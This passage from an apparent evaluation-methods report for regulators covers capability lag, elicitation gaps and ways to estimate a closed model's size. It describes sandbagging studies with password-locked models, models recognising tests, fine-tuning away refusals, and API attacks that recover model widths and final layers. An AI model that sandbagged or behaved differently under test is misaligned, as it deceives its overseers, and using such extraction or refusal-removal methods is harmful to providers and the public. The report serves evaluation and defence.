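One remedy is to fit a separate scale for each domain. When CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, it matched a model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cyberattack. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes similar scales for mathematics, software and cyberattack. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 points overall. But splitting the data leaves fewer tests for each estimate. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider uncertainty interval than other models in cyberattack because its level came from a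 single benchmark.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If they released nothing better for a year, a rival that also made no progress would fall another 12 months behind, even though the difference in ability stayed the same. A percentage gap, on the other hand, doesn't show how long it would take to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Two weeks later, CAISI found a lag of eight months. Both figures can be right, because a few points on a test that is nearly too easy may represent months of progress.

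The number also leaves out cost. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with the better model. The extra attempts help only if V4 sometimes succeeds, but on tasks where it does, it may be the more dangerous model.

For AISI, the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. A regulator planning defences should use the lag for the specific danger, name the older model used as the match, and list the tests behind the comparison. It should also plan for a lag shorter than the average. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese models have been as low as four months, and with that lag a defence that takes eight months to build would be four months late.

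## How far a test score can fall short of what a model can do

A score, or a lag in months, describes what a model did under one assessor's conditions. Other people may get more out of the model, since a failure may mean only that the assessor did not bring the ability out. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and researchers call the difference between the score and what the model can do the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the model was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

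### Prompts, scaffolds and reasoning effort

A faulty set-up can hide almost all of a model's ability, as it did in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3. Once the set-up works, a more elaborate scaffold may add little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons that models reached with the companies' own coding tools and with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

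This gives some reassurance about CAISI's scores, which also come from a ReAct agent. But METR tested only two models, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger scaffold effects in data from a public leaderboard of agents. They write that it sometimes makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold is running as which model.

The reasoning setting can matter just as much. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of 161 general agent tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 57.8% at low effort and 60.2% at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, with almost all of the gain between medium and high. An assessor therefore can't apply the correction measured on one model to another. It is safer to try several scaffolds and every effort setting on a sample of tasks, then read the failures. When METR did this, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line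 breaks.

### Token budgets

Most agent tests stop the model after a set number of tokens. Until late 2025 this rarely mattered, because models usually got stuck long before they reached the limit. The limit now matters more, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. When the UK institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private hacking tasks, models needed more than 10 million to solve about 8% of them. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

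Raising the token limit has a larger effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability on 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours on 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI estimated the open-weight lag on short hacking tasks using the 2.5 million limit, so the lag could be different with as many tokens as a serious attacker would use.

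McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the same holds outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI ten attempts at each task, with very large budgets and almost unlimited chances to submit an answer. In half the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual limit.

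| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

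The FrontierMath figure is rough, because the test had only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models. More tokens do help on the two software tests, where AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million raised performance by about 25%. The gains measured there are small because the usual limits already capture most of the benefit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual small token budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

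Even in cybersecurity, larger budgets do not always raise scores much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a negligible improvement for one model on the hacking test Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench but not on a test of defensive security work.

An assessor can see whether the budget was too small by plotting the score against the tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve as

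(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. One study treats a slope below one point as nearly flat. All ten models it examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens.

Token budgets in different units are easy to misread. In the worked example given earlier for SWE-Bench Verified, about 500,000 weighted tokens corresponded to 20 million total tokens, so CAISI's limit of 500,000 weighted tokens may be much closer to AISI's 50 million than it looks. A government can also afford a large budget. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average at the 50 million limit, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550.

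### Refusals

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates the effect by multiplying how often a model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on related harmless questions. Suppose a small model answers 40% of the harmless questions correctly, a large one answers 80%, and both comply with one dangerous request in ten. Their effective scores are 4% and 8%. If someone removes the refusals, the scores rise to 40% and 80%, so the original scores were 36 points too low for the small model and 72 points too low for the large one. In the two model families studied, this gap widened with size. The measure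 is only a proxy, because a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

Refusals do not lower every score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, so its trained refusals probably lowered its score on that test very little. It did refuse some sensitive biology questions, and an assessor with the weights would learn more about its abilities there by testing a version that doesn't refuse. On a hosted model, a filter can make the score even harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code had to search the logs for answers that an older model had supplied in its place.

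### Further training after release

Anyone who downloads a model can train it to be better at something dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to simulate an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

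For biology, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than human experts at correcting protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the internal biology tests and lower on the others.

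Researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles to improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but this made little difference. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several proposed steps, added four points at most. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more hacking practice did not fix.

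OpenAI used these results to support its decision to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a low estimate of what the model could do at most. The paper acknowledges that the training sets were small, that the scaffolds were simple, and that no one tried to restore the dangerous texts OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison.

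The cyber result should not reassure a regulator about other models, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which may have left little for another round to add. Z.ai has more resources than most attackers, but its jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much untapped ability a base model can have.

Few regulators could repeat the OpenAI study for every release. But they can remove refusals with a short round of training, test the strongest modified copies that other people publish, and reserve a full worst-case study for models that already score close to a danger threshold.

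### Sandbagging

A model may also do badly on a test even when nothing in the set-up prevents it from doing well. This is called sandbagging, and it could come from a developer who wants to pass an inspection, from a clumsy attempt to remove a dangerous skill, or from the model's own choice.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well testers can detect deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. One team at the UK institute and its partners prepared five versions of an open-weight Llama model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that these models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were which. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and study the models' internal activity, but could not train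 the models. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly classified all three remaining models as sandbagging.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct examples. They classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. Training on a single worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but detection remained hard because the same training sometimes improved honest models too.

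This is more encouraging than the detection scores for a regulator that wants to know what a model can do. If a model scores 30% before such training and 60% after it, the regulator should plan for 60%, whatever the reason for the gain. It needs to show deliberate concealment only if it wants to accuse the developer, and the higher score alone is not enough to show that.

Taylor and colleagues' result comes from only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from a practice round. An ability hidden behind a trained password may also be easier to recover than one that a model withholds without being trained to. Retraining requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovered hidden abilities in eleven models by changing their internal activity instead, but an outsider cannot do this through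 an ordinary API either. An assessor with only an API can look for oddities, such as a sharp drop in the score for one dangerous skill between two versions of a model, and treat them as a reason to seek deeper access.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can deliberately behave differently in a test only if it can detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In every closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

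A model can recognise a test without saying so. In Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the UK institute says that the model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute asked each model to pick the test out of two conversations, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 72% of the time. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, saw early versions of Opus 4.6 remark on being tested so often that it declined to give a formal assessment of whether the model's behaviour was safe.

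There is much less evidence that recognising a test changes a model's results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models said they were being tested and then behaved much as before. It also cites findings that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic reports that recognition had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5, which mentions tests much more often than earlier models. Most of this work concerns how models behave, not how well they perform, so it is a reason for caution about capability scores, but it doesn't show that any particular score is too low. Assessors can reduce the risk by building tasks from real work and using EvalDetectBench to find which of their tests are easiest to recognise.

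### Scores that are too high

Some test conditions can also inflate a score. Besides memorised answers, the main cause is help that a model would not get in real use. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

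Whether this help is realistic depends on the task. An attacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but a patient with a medical question can't check a list of answers against an official key. Testing on a simulated network without defenders can also raise a score. A score is a lower bound only under the test's conditions, so a regulator should not assume the model would do at least as well outside them.

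### Whether to add a margin

An assessor can report the score as measured or add a margin for ability the test may have missed. Other people can reproduce a measured score, so a provider that disputes it can rerun the test, but a margin can't be checked this way. However, the measured score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and a regulator that treats it as a best estimate will tend to underestimate models. If a model's weights have been released openly, the regulator cannot correct that mistake by withdrawing them.

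The margin that an assessor adds to a test score needs a limit, or the test will stop separating dangerous models from the rest. Suppose a score above 50% counts as dangerous, and three models score 15%, 25% and 45%. Adding 10 points for weak prompts, 12 for a small budget and 20 for further training would put all three above 50%. Adding these figures together may also count some ability twice, because a better scaffold and a bigger budget can help a model complete the same tasks.

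Assessors can solve this by basing the margin on a particular attacker and on measurements of the model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI providers already requires signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Suppose the relevant attacker can use four times as many tokens as the assessor. If the last doubling added two points, two more doublings would add about four. If a short round of training on a sample of tasks added another three, the margin would be at most seven points. The models could then score up to 22%, 32% and 52%, and only the last would need a closer look.

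The assessor should publish the measured score and the margin separately, with the evidence for each part, and revise the margin when tokens become cheaper or someone releases a stronger modified copy. The margin cannot include sandbagging, because nobody has the data to put a general number on it. The assessor should instead report whether it trained the model on correct examples and how that affected the score. When comparing models, it is usually better to leave margins out and put the same effort into each model, because adding a margin to only one can reverse the ranking.

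## Estimating a hidden model's size from its answers, speed and price

A regulator may need to know a model's parameter count as well as its capability, to estimate its training compute or help decide whether to designate it under the EU AI Act. For a closed model, an assessor has to infer the count from things that change with size, such as how many obscure facts the model knows, how its output probabilities vary together, or the service's speed and price.

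### Facts that take up room

Developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, so a recent small model can match an older large one on many tests. But reasoning can't supply a fact such as the year a provincial museum opened, so a model can reliably give that year only if it has stored it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to estimate a model's size. Experiments that Li cites put a model's storage capacity at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a founding year takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters that stored nothing else could hold at most about 220 million such facts.

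Most facts appear only rarely on the web, and larger models retain more of these. Li tests a sample of a model's knowledge with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easy questions include the capital of Norway, and the hard ones include where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends. Many of the hard questions require both the research field of a little-known computer scientist and one example of their work, so guessing the field correctly does not earn full marks.

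Six reference models set the tiers, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question goes into the fourth tier, for example, if Qwen 3 235B can answer it but the smaller Qwen 3 32B cannot. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six can answer.

Li then gave the test to open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line relating their scores to the logarithm of their parameter counts. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used 89 models and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

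### What a scoring rule did to the estimate

Two outside researchers reran Li's code and found that it did not match the paper. To discourage guessing, the first version took off a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so their scores on the hardest tiers should have been far below zero. The paper said these scores were left negative, but the code replaced them with zero.

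Suppose a small model gets 10 of a tier's 200 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines to answer 40. Its score for the tier is (10 − 150) / 200, or −70%. Replacing that score with zero adds 10 points to its average over the seven tiers. Small models gained the most from this, which made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a much larger difference in size.

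The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places had the same name. When they removed those questions and restored the negative scores, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They concluded that the estimates depend too heavily on the choice of method, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion as the right answer.

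Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. The new version has no penalty for wrong answers, leaves out 89 questions and uses 93 open models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also discloses that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction, so others have good reason to check the rest of the code. The revised paper shows how the estimate changes with the scoring rule. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the open models' scores that size explains.

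| Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² | 90% interval, times or divided by | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot occur | 0.91 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.25 | Set to zero | 0.94 | 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
| −0.25 | Kept | 0.93 | 2.7 | 3.0 trillion |
| −1 | Set to zero | 0.93 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | Kept | 0.83 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |

The first four rules fit the open models about equally well, yet their estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 3.0 to 4.9 trillion parameters. Regulators therefore cannot tell which rule is right for a closed model from how well each fits models of known size. Li chose not to penalize wrong answers, sensibly, because that leaves nothing to adjust, but the rule scores a model that admits ignorance no higher than one that guesses.

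### How a few points become a factor of ten

The revised line is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log₁₀(N) is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3.67, which makes N about 4,700. Because the line gives the logarithm of the size, an error of e in the score multiplies the estimated size by 10^(e/0.159).

| Error in the score | Estimated size is wrong by a factor of |
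|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.16 |
| 5 points | 2.1 |
| 8 points | 3.2 |
| 16 points | 10 |

To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some errors were much larger. Li's method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. The revised paper also lists GLM-5.2 among the closed models, although its weights are public, so it provides an accidental check. The estimate was 1.0 trillion, about 1.4 times the true size of 753 billion.

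A model's score can also change for reasons unrelated to size. Turning on reasoning, which left the weights unchanged, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12. The average gain across 30 models was only 2.3 points. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the few calibration models with more than a trillion parameters, so it strongly affects the part of the line that matters most for leading closed models.

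Refusals can have an even larger effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters on Li's line. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which corresponds to 49 billion. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model declined 15%. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Regulators cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the difference is due to refusals and how much to a change in size.

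The method also assumes that newer models do not store facts more efficiently than older ones. Li checked this on 100 open models with known release dates. Among models of the same size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). If facts had become as compressible as reasoning skill, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size, so an ordinary benchmark is a poor measure of size. The outside researchers' checks supported the finding about facts. But if scores rose by 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, a model released two years later would score 8 points higher and look three times as large.

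For mixture-of-experts models, the score correlates more strongly with the total number of parameters (R² of 0.67) than with the number of active parameters (R² of 0.41), which makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts. Part of the difference may be because the open models tested vary little in active parameters, which makes any relationship harder to see.

### A minimum size from famous books

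*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to establish only a minimum for a model's size. The test uses 37 texts that almost any large training set contains, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each query gives the model between 4 and 24 consecutive words from a text, and the model predicts the next one. Larger models have memorized more of these texts, so they predict the correct word more often. Nikolić added four obscure texts for comparison, took 100 passages of each of six lengths from every text, and worded each request in five ways. This produced 123,000 short queries, totaling only a few million tokens.

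A statistical method called principal component analysis then reduces each model's hundreds of scores to one number, z, chosen to separate the models as widely as possible. Nikolić calibrated it on 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Their sizes followed

size in billions ≈ 41 × e^(0.62z),

so each extra unit of z multiplies the size by about 1.86. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound. Nikolić also compares the model with each dense model, text by text. If it predicts significantly better than one of them, Nikolić takes it to be at least as large. The final result is whichever bound is higher.

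Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion parameters. The formula gave 667 billion, which halves to 334 billion, but the model also outperformed a dense model with 405 billion, so its final bound was 405 billion. Across 16 mixture-of-experts models, the bound was always below the true size and ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Sixteen successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. The bound also came close to failing for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, because the formula gave 302 billion, which halves to 151 billion.

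For closed models, the bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. These bounds are too loose to support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. If a bound of 111 billion can be anywhere from 11% to 86% of the true size, the model could have anywhere from about 130 billion to a trillion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both got exactly 405 billion, the most the comparison could show, because its largest dense models are that size.

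The two methods contradict each other on Claude Sonnet 4. Li's method estimates 49 billion parameters, with an upper limit of about 160 billion, while Nikolić's estimates at least 405 billion. Refusals probably explain the gap, because a cautious model is less likely to refuse Nikolić's test, which asks for the next word of a famous book. An assessor should therefore run both tests and count the refusals before reporting a size.

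Nikolić's test works only if the assessor can turn reasoning off, since a model that reasons first may do better than its memory alone would allow. This ruled out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series. A developer could lower the result by training a model to forget the books, perhaps to avoid copyright disputes, and heavy training on code could have the same effect by accident. The result would still be a true lower bound on the model's size, but a less useful one. Extra training on the same books would be worse, because it could push the bound above the model's real size.

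### Width from output probabilities

A model's width is how many internal numbers its final layer combines to score each token in the vocabulary. For example, an invented model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens would combine two internal numbers, x and y, into four scores.

| Prompt | x and y (hidden) | Token A: x | Token B: y | Token C: x + y | Token D: 2x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
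| 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a model of width two scores four tokens, A, B, C and D, and an outsider who sees only the scores records them in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. C's score is always A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so only two columns are independent, however many prompts the outsider tries. This number is the rank of the table, and it equals the model's width. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its table needs at least 4,096 prompts and as many tokens to reveal the width. Rounding also adds small errors to the scores, so in practice the software looks for the point where independent patterns can no longer be distinguished from noise.

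In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to find the widths of two OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). For under $20, they also recovered the models' final layers, apart from symmetries that the outputs cannot reveal. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who later described the ellipse signature, published a similar attack at about the same time.

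Both attacks relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50% and another has 10%. Lowering the second token's score by 1 divides its weight by e, from 10 to 3.7. The total weight falls from 100 to 93.7, so the most likely token's probability rises to 50 / 93.7, or 53.4%. An outsider who sees only that rise can calculate the hidden 10%, then repeat the process for every token.

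Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers then removed or restricted these features, perhaps in response. Their own method, NightVision, needs only the probability of the token the model chose. They send 20,000 prompts, each made of five random characters such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, because nonsense makes many different next tokens plausible. They repeat each prompt up to a million times to collect the probabilities of many tokens. They then discard prompts and tokens until the remaining table of probabilities has no gaps, and estimate its rank.

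In tests on 32 open models, the average error in estimated width was 23%. The estimate was within 10% of the true width for 12 models, and exact for four of those. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. With too few samples, the method misses some of the independent patterns and underestimates the width, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B.

The cost makes NightVision impractical for most regulators. A typical run takes about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $1 per million. With a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the run would take more than seven years. Chauvin and colleagues found that most services on OpenRouter also return no probabilities.

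### Depth from response time

A model's depth is its number of layers. To estimate it, Ellis and colleagues send very long prompts and ask for a single token in reply, so that the service spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. For long prompts, the time grows roughly in proportion to

layers × width × (prompt length)².

Researchers measure how running time increases with the number of layers in known models, then use that relationship to estimate how many layers a hidden model has. Suppose a known model has 32 layers, and a hidden model of the same width takes 1.5 times as long on the same hardware, after subtracting fixed delays. The hidden model should have about 48 layers.

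A common rule of thumb turns width and depth into a parameter count:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width².

In a typical layer, the part that relates tokens to one another (attention) has about 4 × width² parameters, and the part that processes each token separately has about 8 × width², or about 12 × width² in total. For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the rule gives 12 × 32 × 4,096², or about 6.4 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has these dimensions but has 8.0 billion parameters. The rule leaves out about 1 billion parameters that convert tokens into internal numbers and back. The rest of the difference is in the layers, which are slightly larger than the rule assumes.

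The rule greatly underestimates the total size of mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, so the rule gives 2.4 billion parameters. That is fairly close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters but only 8% of its 30.5 billion total.

Errors in width and depth partly cancel because the timing fixes their product. If the width is 23% too low, the depth comes out about 30% too high and the parameter count 23% too low. If the depth were correct, the same error in width would make the count 41% too low. Even so, for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. The width estimates were less accurate for these models than for the whole group of 32, which suggests the method may be unreliable for a model a hundred times larger.

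Ellis and colleagues also ran all the models themselves, whereas on a public service, other customers' requests can slow the replies, and the provider can split the model across an unknown number of chips. Ellis and colleagues have not tested the timing method on mixture-of-experts models in real services, which is the case a regulator is most likely to face.

### What speed and price can show

Speed and price are the cheapest evidence to collect, because providers publish their prices and anyone can time a reply. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains how they relate to size. To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters from memory and perform two operations with each. In the simplest case, with one chip and a dense model, the time per token is whichever of these is longer:

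- reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters / memory speed
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size / arithmetic speed

The batch size is the number of requests the chip handles at once. For mixture-of-experts models, the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters. The time spent reading parameters from memory is less clear, because requests in a batch use different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model.

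Suppose a service writes 100 tokens a second using eight chips, each reading 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second. In the hundredth of a second that each token takes, the chips can read at most 264 GB. That is enough for 132 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 264 billion at 8 bits or 528 billion at 4 bits. With 16 chips, all three figures double. An outsider usually knows neither the precision nor the number of chips, so the same speed could mean anything from 132 billion parameters to more than a trillion.

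Adding chips also adds delays, because the chips must exchange results. In Erdil's formula for the fastest possible service, the time per token grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count if the number of layers stays the same. A model eight times larger would take about twice as long per token, so a twofold error in judging the speed would lead to a roughly eightfold error in the size estimate.

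Open models show that simple comparisons of price or speed can give misleading estimates of size. Erdil cites one host that ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. An assessor who knew only the smaller model's size and assumed that price rises in proportion to size would estimate the larger one at 36 billion parameters. Assuming that speed falls in proportion to size would give 21 billion.

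The batch size, the number of requests a chip processes at once, can change the cost even more. With 16-bit parameters and a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cost per token keeps falling until the batch reaches about 300 requests. A service that handles 30 at a time would pay about ten times as much per token for the same model. A regulator who estimates size from price can therefore overestimate the size of a model that gets little use.

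The profit margin is usually the largest unknown. At $2 an hour per chip, $10 buys five hours of computing, enough arithmetic to produce a million tokens with a model of 9 trillion active parameters. GPT-4o cost $10 per million tokens, and Epoch AI estimated from its price and speed that it had about 200 billion parameters, as reported in The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Price alone would have allowed a model 45 times larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives a guess of 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which depends on Anthropic having charged well above its costs. Epoch AI calls its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain".

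When several companies host the same open model, competition keeps prices near costs. Erdil found that hosts of the two Llama models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The developer of a closed model has no rival selling the same product, so its price can be further above cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A model that is cheaper than one released a year earlier may therefore be smaller, or its developer may have better chips and software.

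GPT-4o is one of the few closed models for which several of these methods give a figure. Nikolić's bound is 111 billion parameters, Epoch AI's estimate is 200 billion, and Li's line gives about 390 billion, with an interval from about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. The results are compatible mainly because they are so imprecise.

### From small open models to large closed ones

Assessors can check these methods only on models of known size, and most of those are far smaller than the leading closed models. Nikolić's largest dense model has 405 billion parameters, and the largest model that Ellis and colleagues tested has 30 billion. Li's calibration includes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, but Li warns that it has very little data above one trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the size of the largest model used to calibrate it.

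Li's theory predicts that the share of correct answers in each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. The average of the seven curves looks like a straight line only over a limited range, and nobody knows whether it stays straight beyond 1.6 trillion parameters, so estimates above that size call for caution. Estimates also depend on which models are used for calibration. Using only mixture-of-experts models raises the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters. Closed models may also have seen more text about obscure subjects, which would make them look larger than open models of the same size.

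An assessor can reduce the problem by calibrating on open-weight models from the same developer, if there are any. For a closed model from Alibaba, for instance, the open Qwen models are a better comparison than a mixture of models from around the world. The assessor should also write new fact questions and keep them private, because Li has published the original set and a developer could train on the answers. Li says generating a new set takes a few hours of computing.

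The errors in the table come from models of known size, so an assessor should expect larger ones for a leading closed model.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Tested error | What can defeat or spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (Li) | Answers to about 1,400 questions | Estimate of total parameters | Median factor of 1.5; 90% interval, a factor of 3.2 either way | Refusals lower it; hidden web search or training on the questions raises it |
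| Famous texts (Nikolić) | 123,000 one-word answers, with reasoning off | Lower bound on total parameters | Below the true size for all 16 mixture-of-experts models, at 11% to 86% of it | Forgetting the texts lowers it; extra training on them may make it too high |
| Output probabilities (Ellis and colleagues) | Probability of each chosen token; about 400 billion tokens | Estimate of width | 23% on average, 64% at worst | Withholding the probabilities; too few samples |
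| Response time (Ellis and colleagues) | Width, long prompts and models of known depth | Estimates of depth and, for dense models, total parameters | About 25% for depth and 65% for parameters, using estimated width | Added delays, busy servers, unusual designs |
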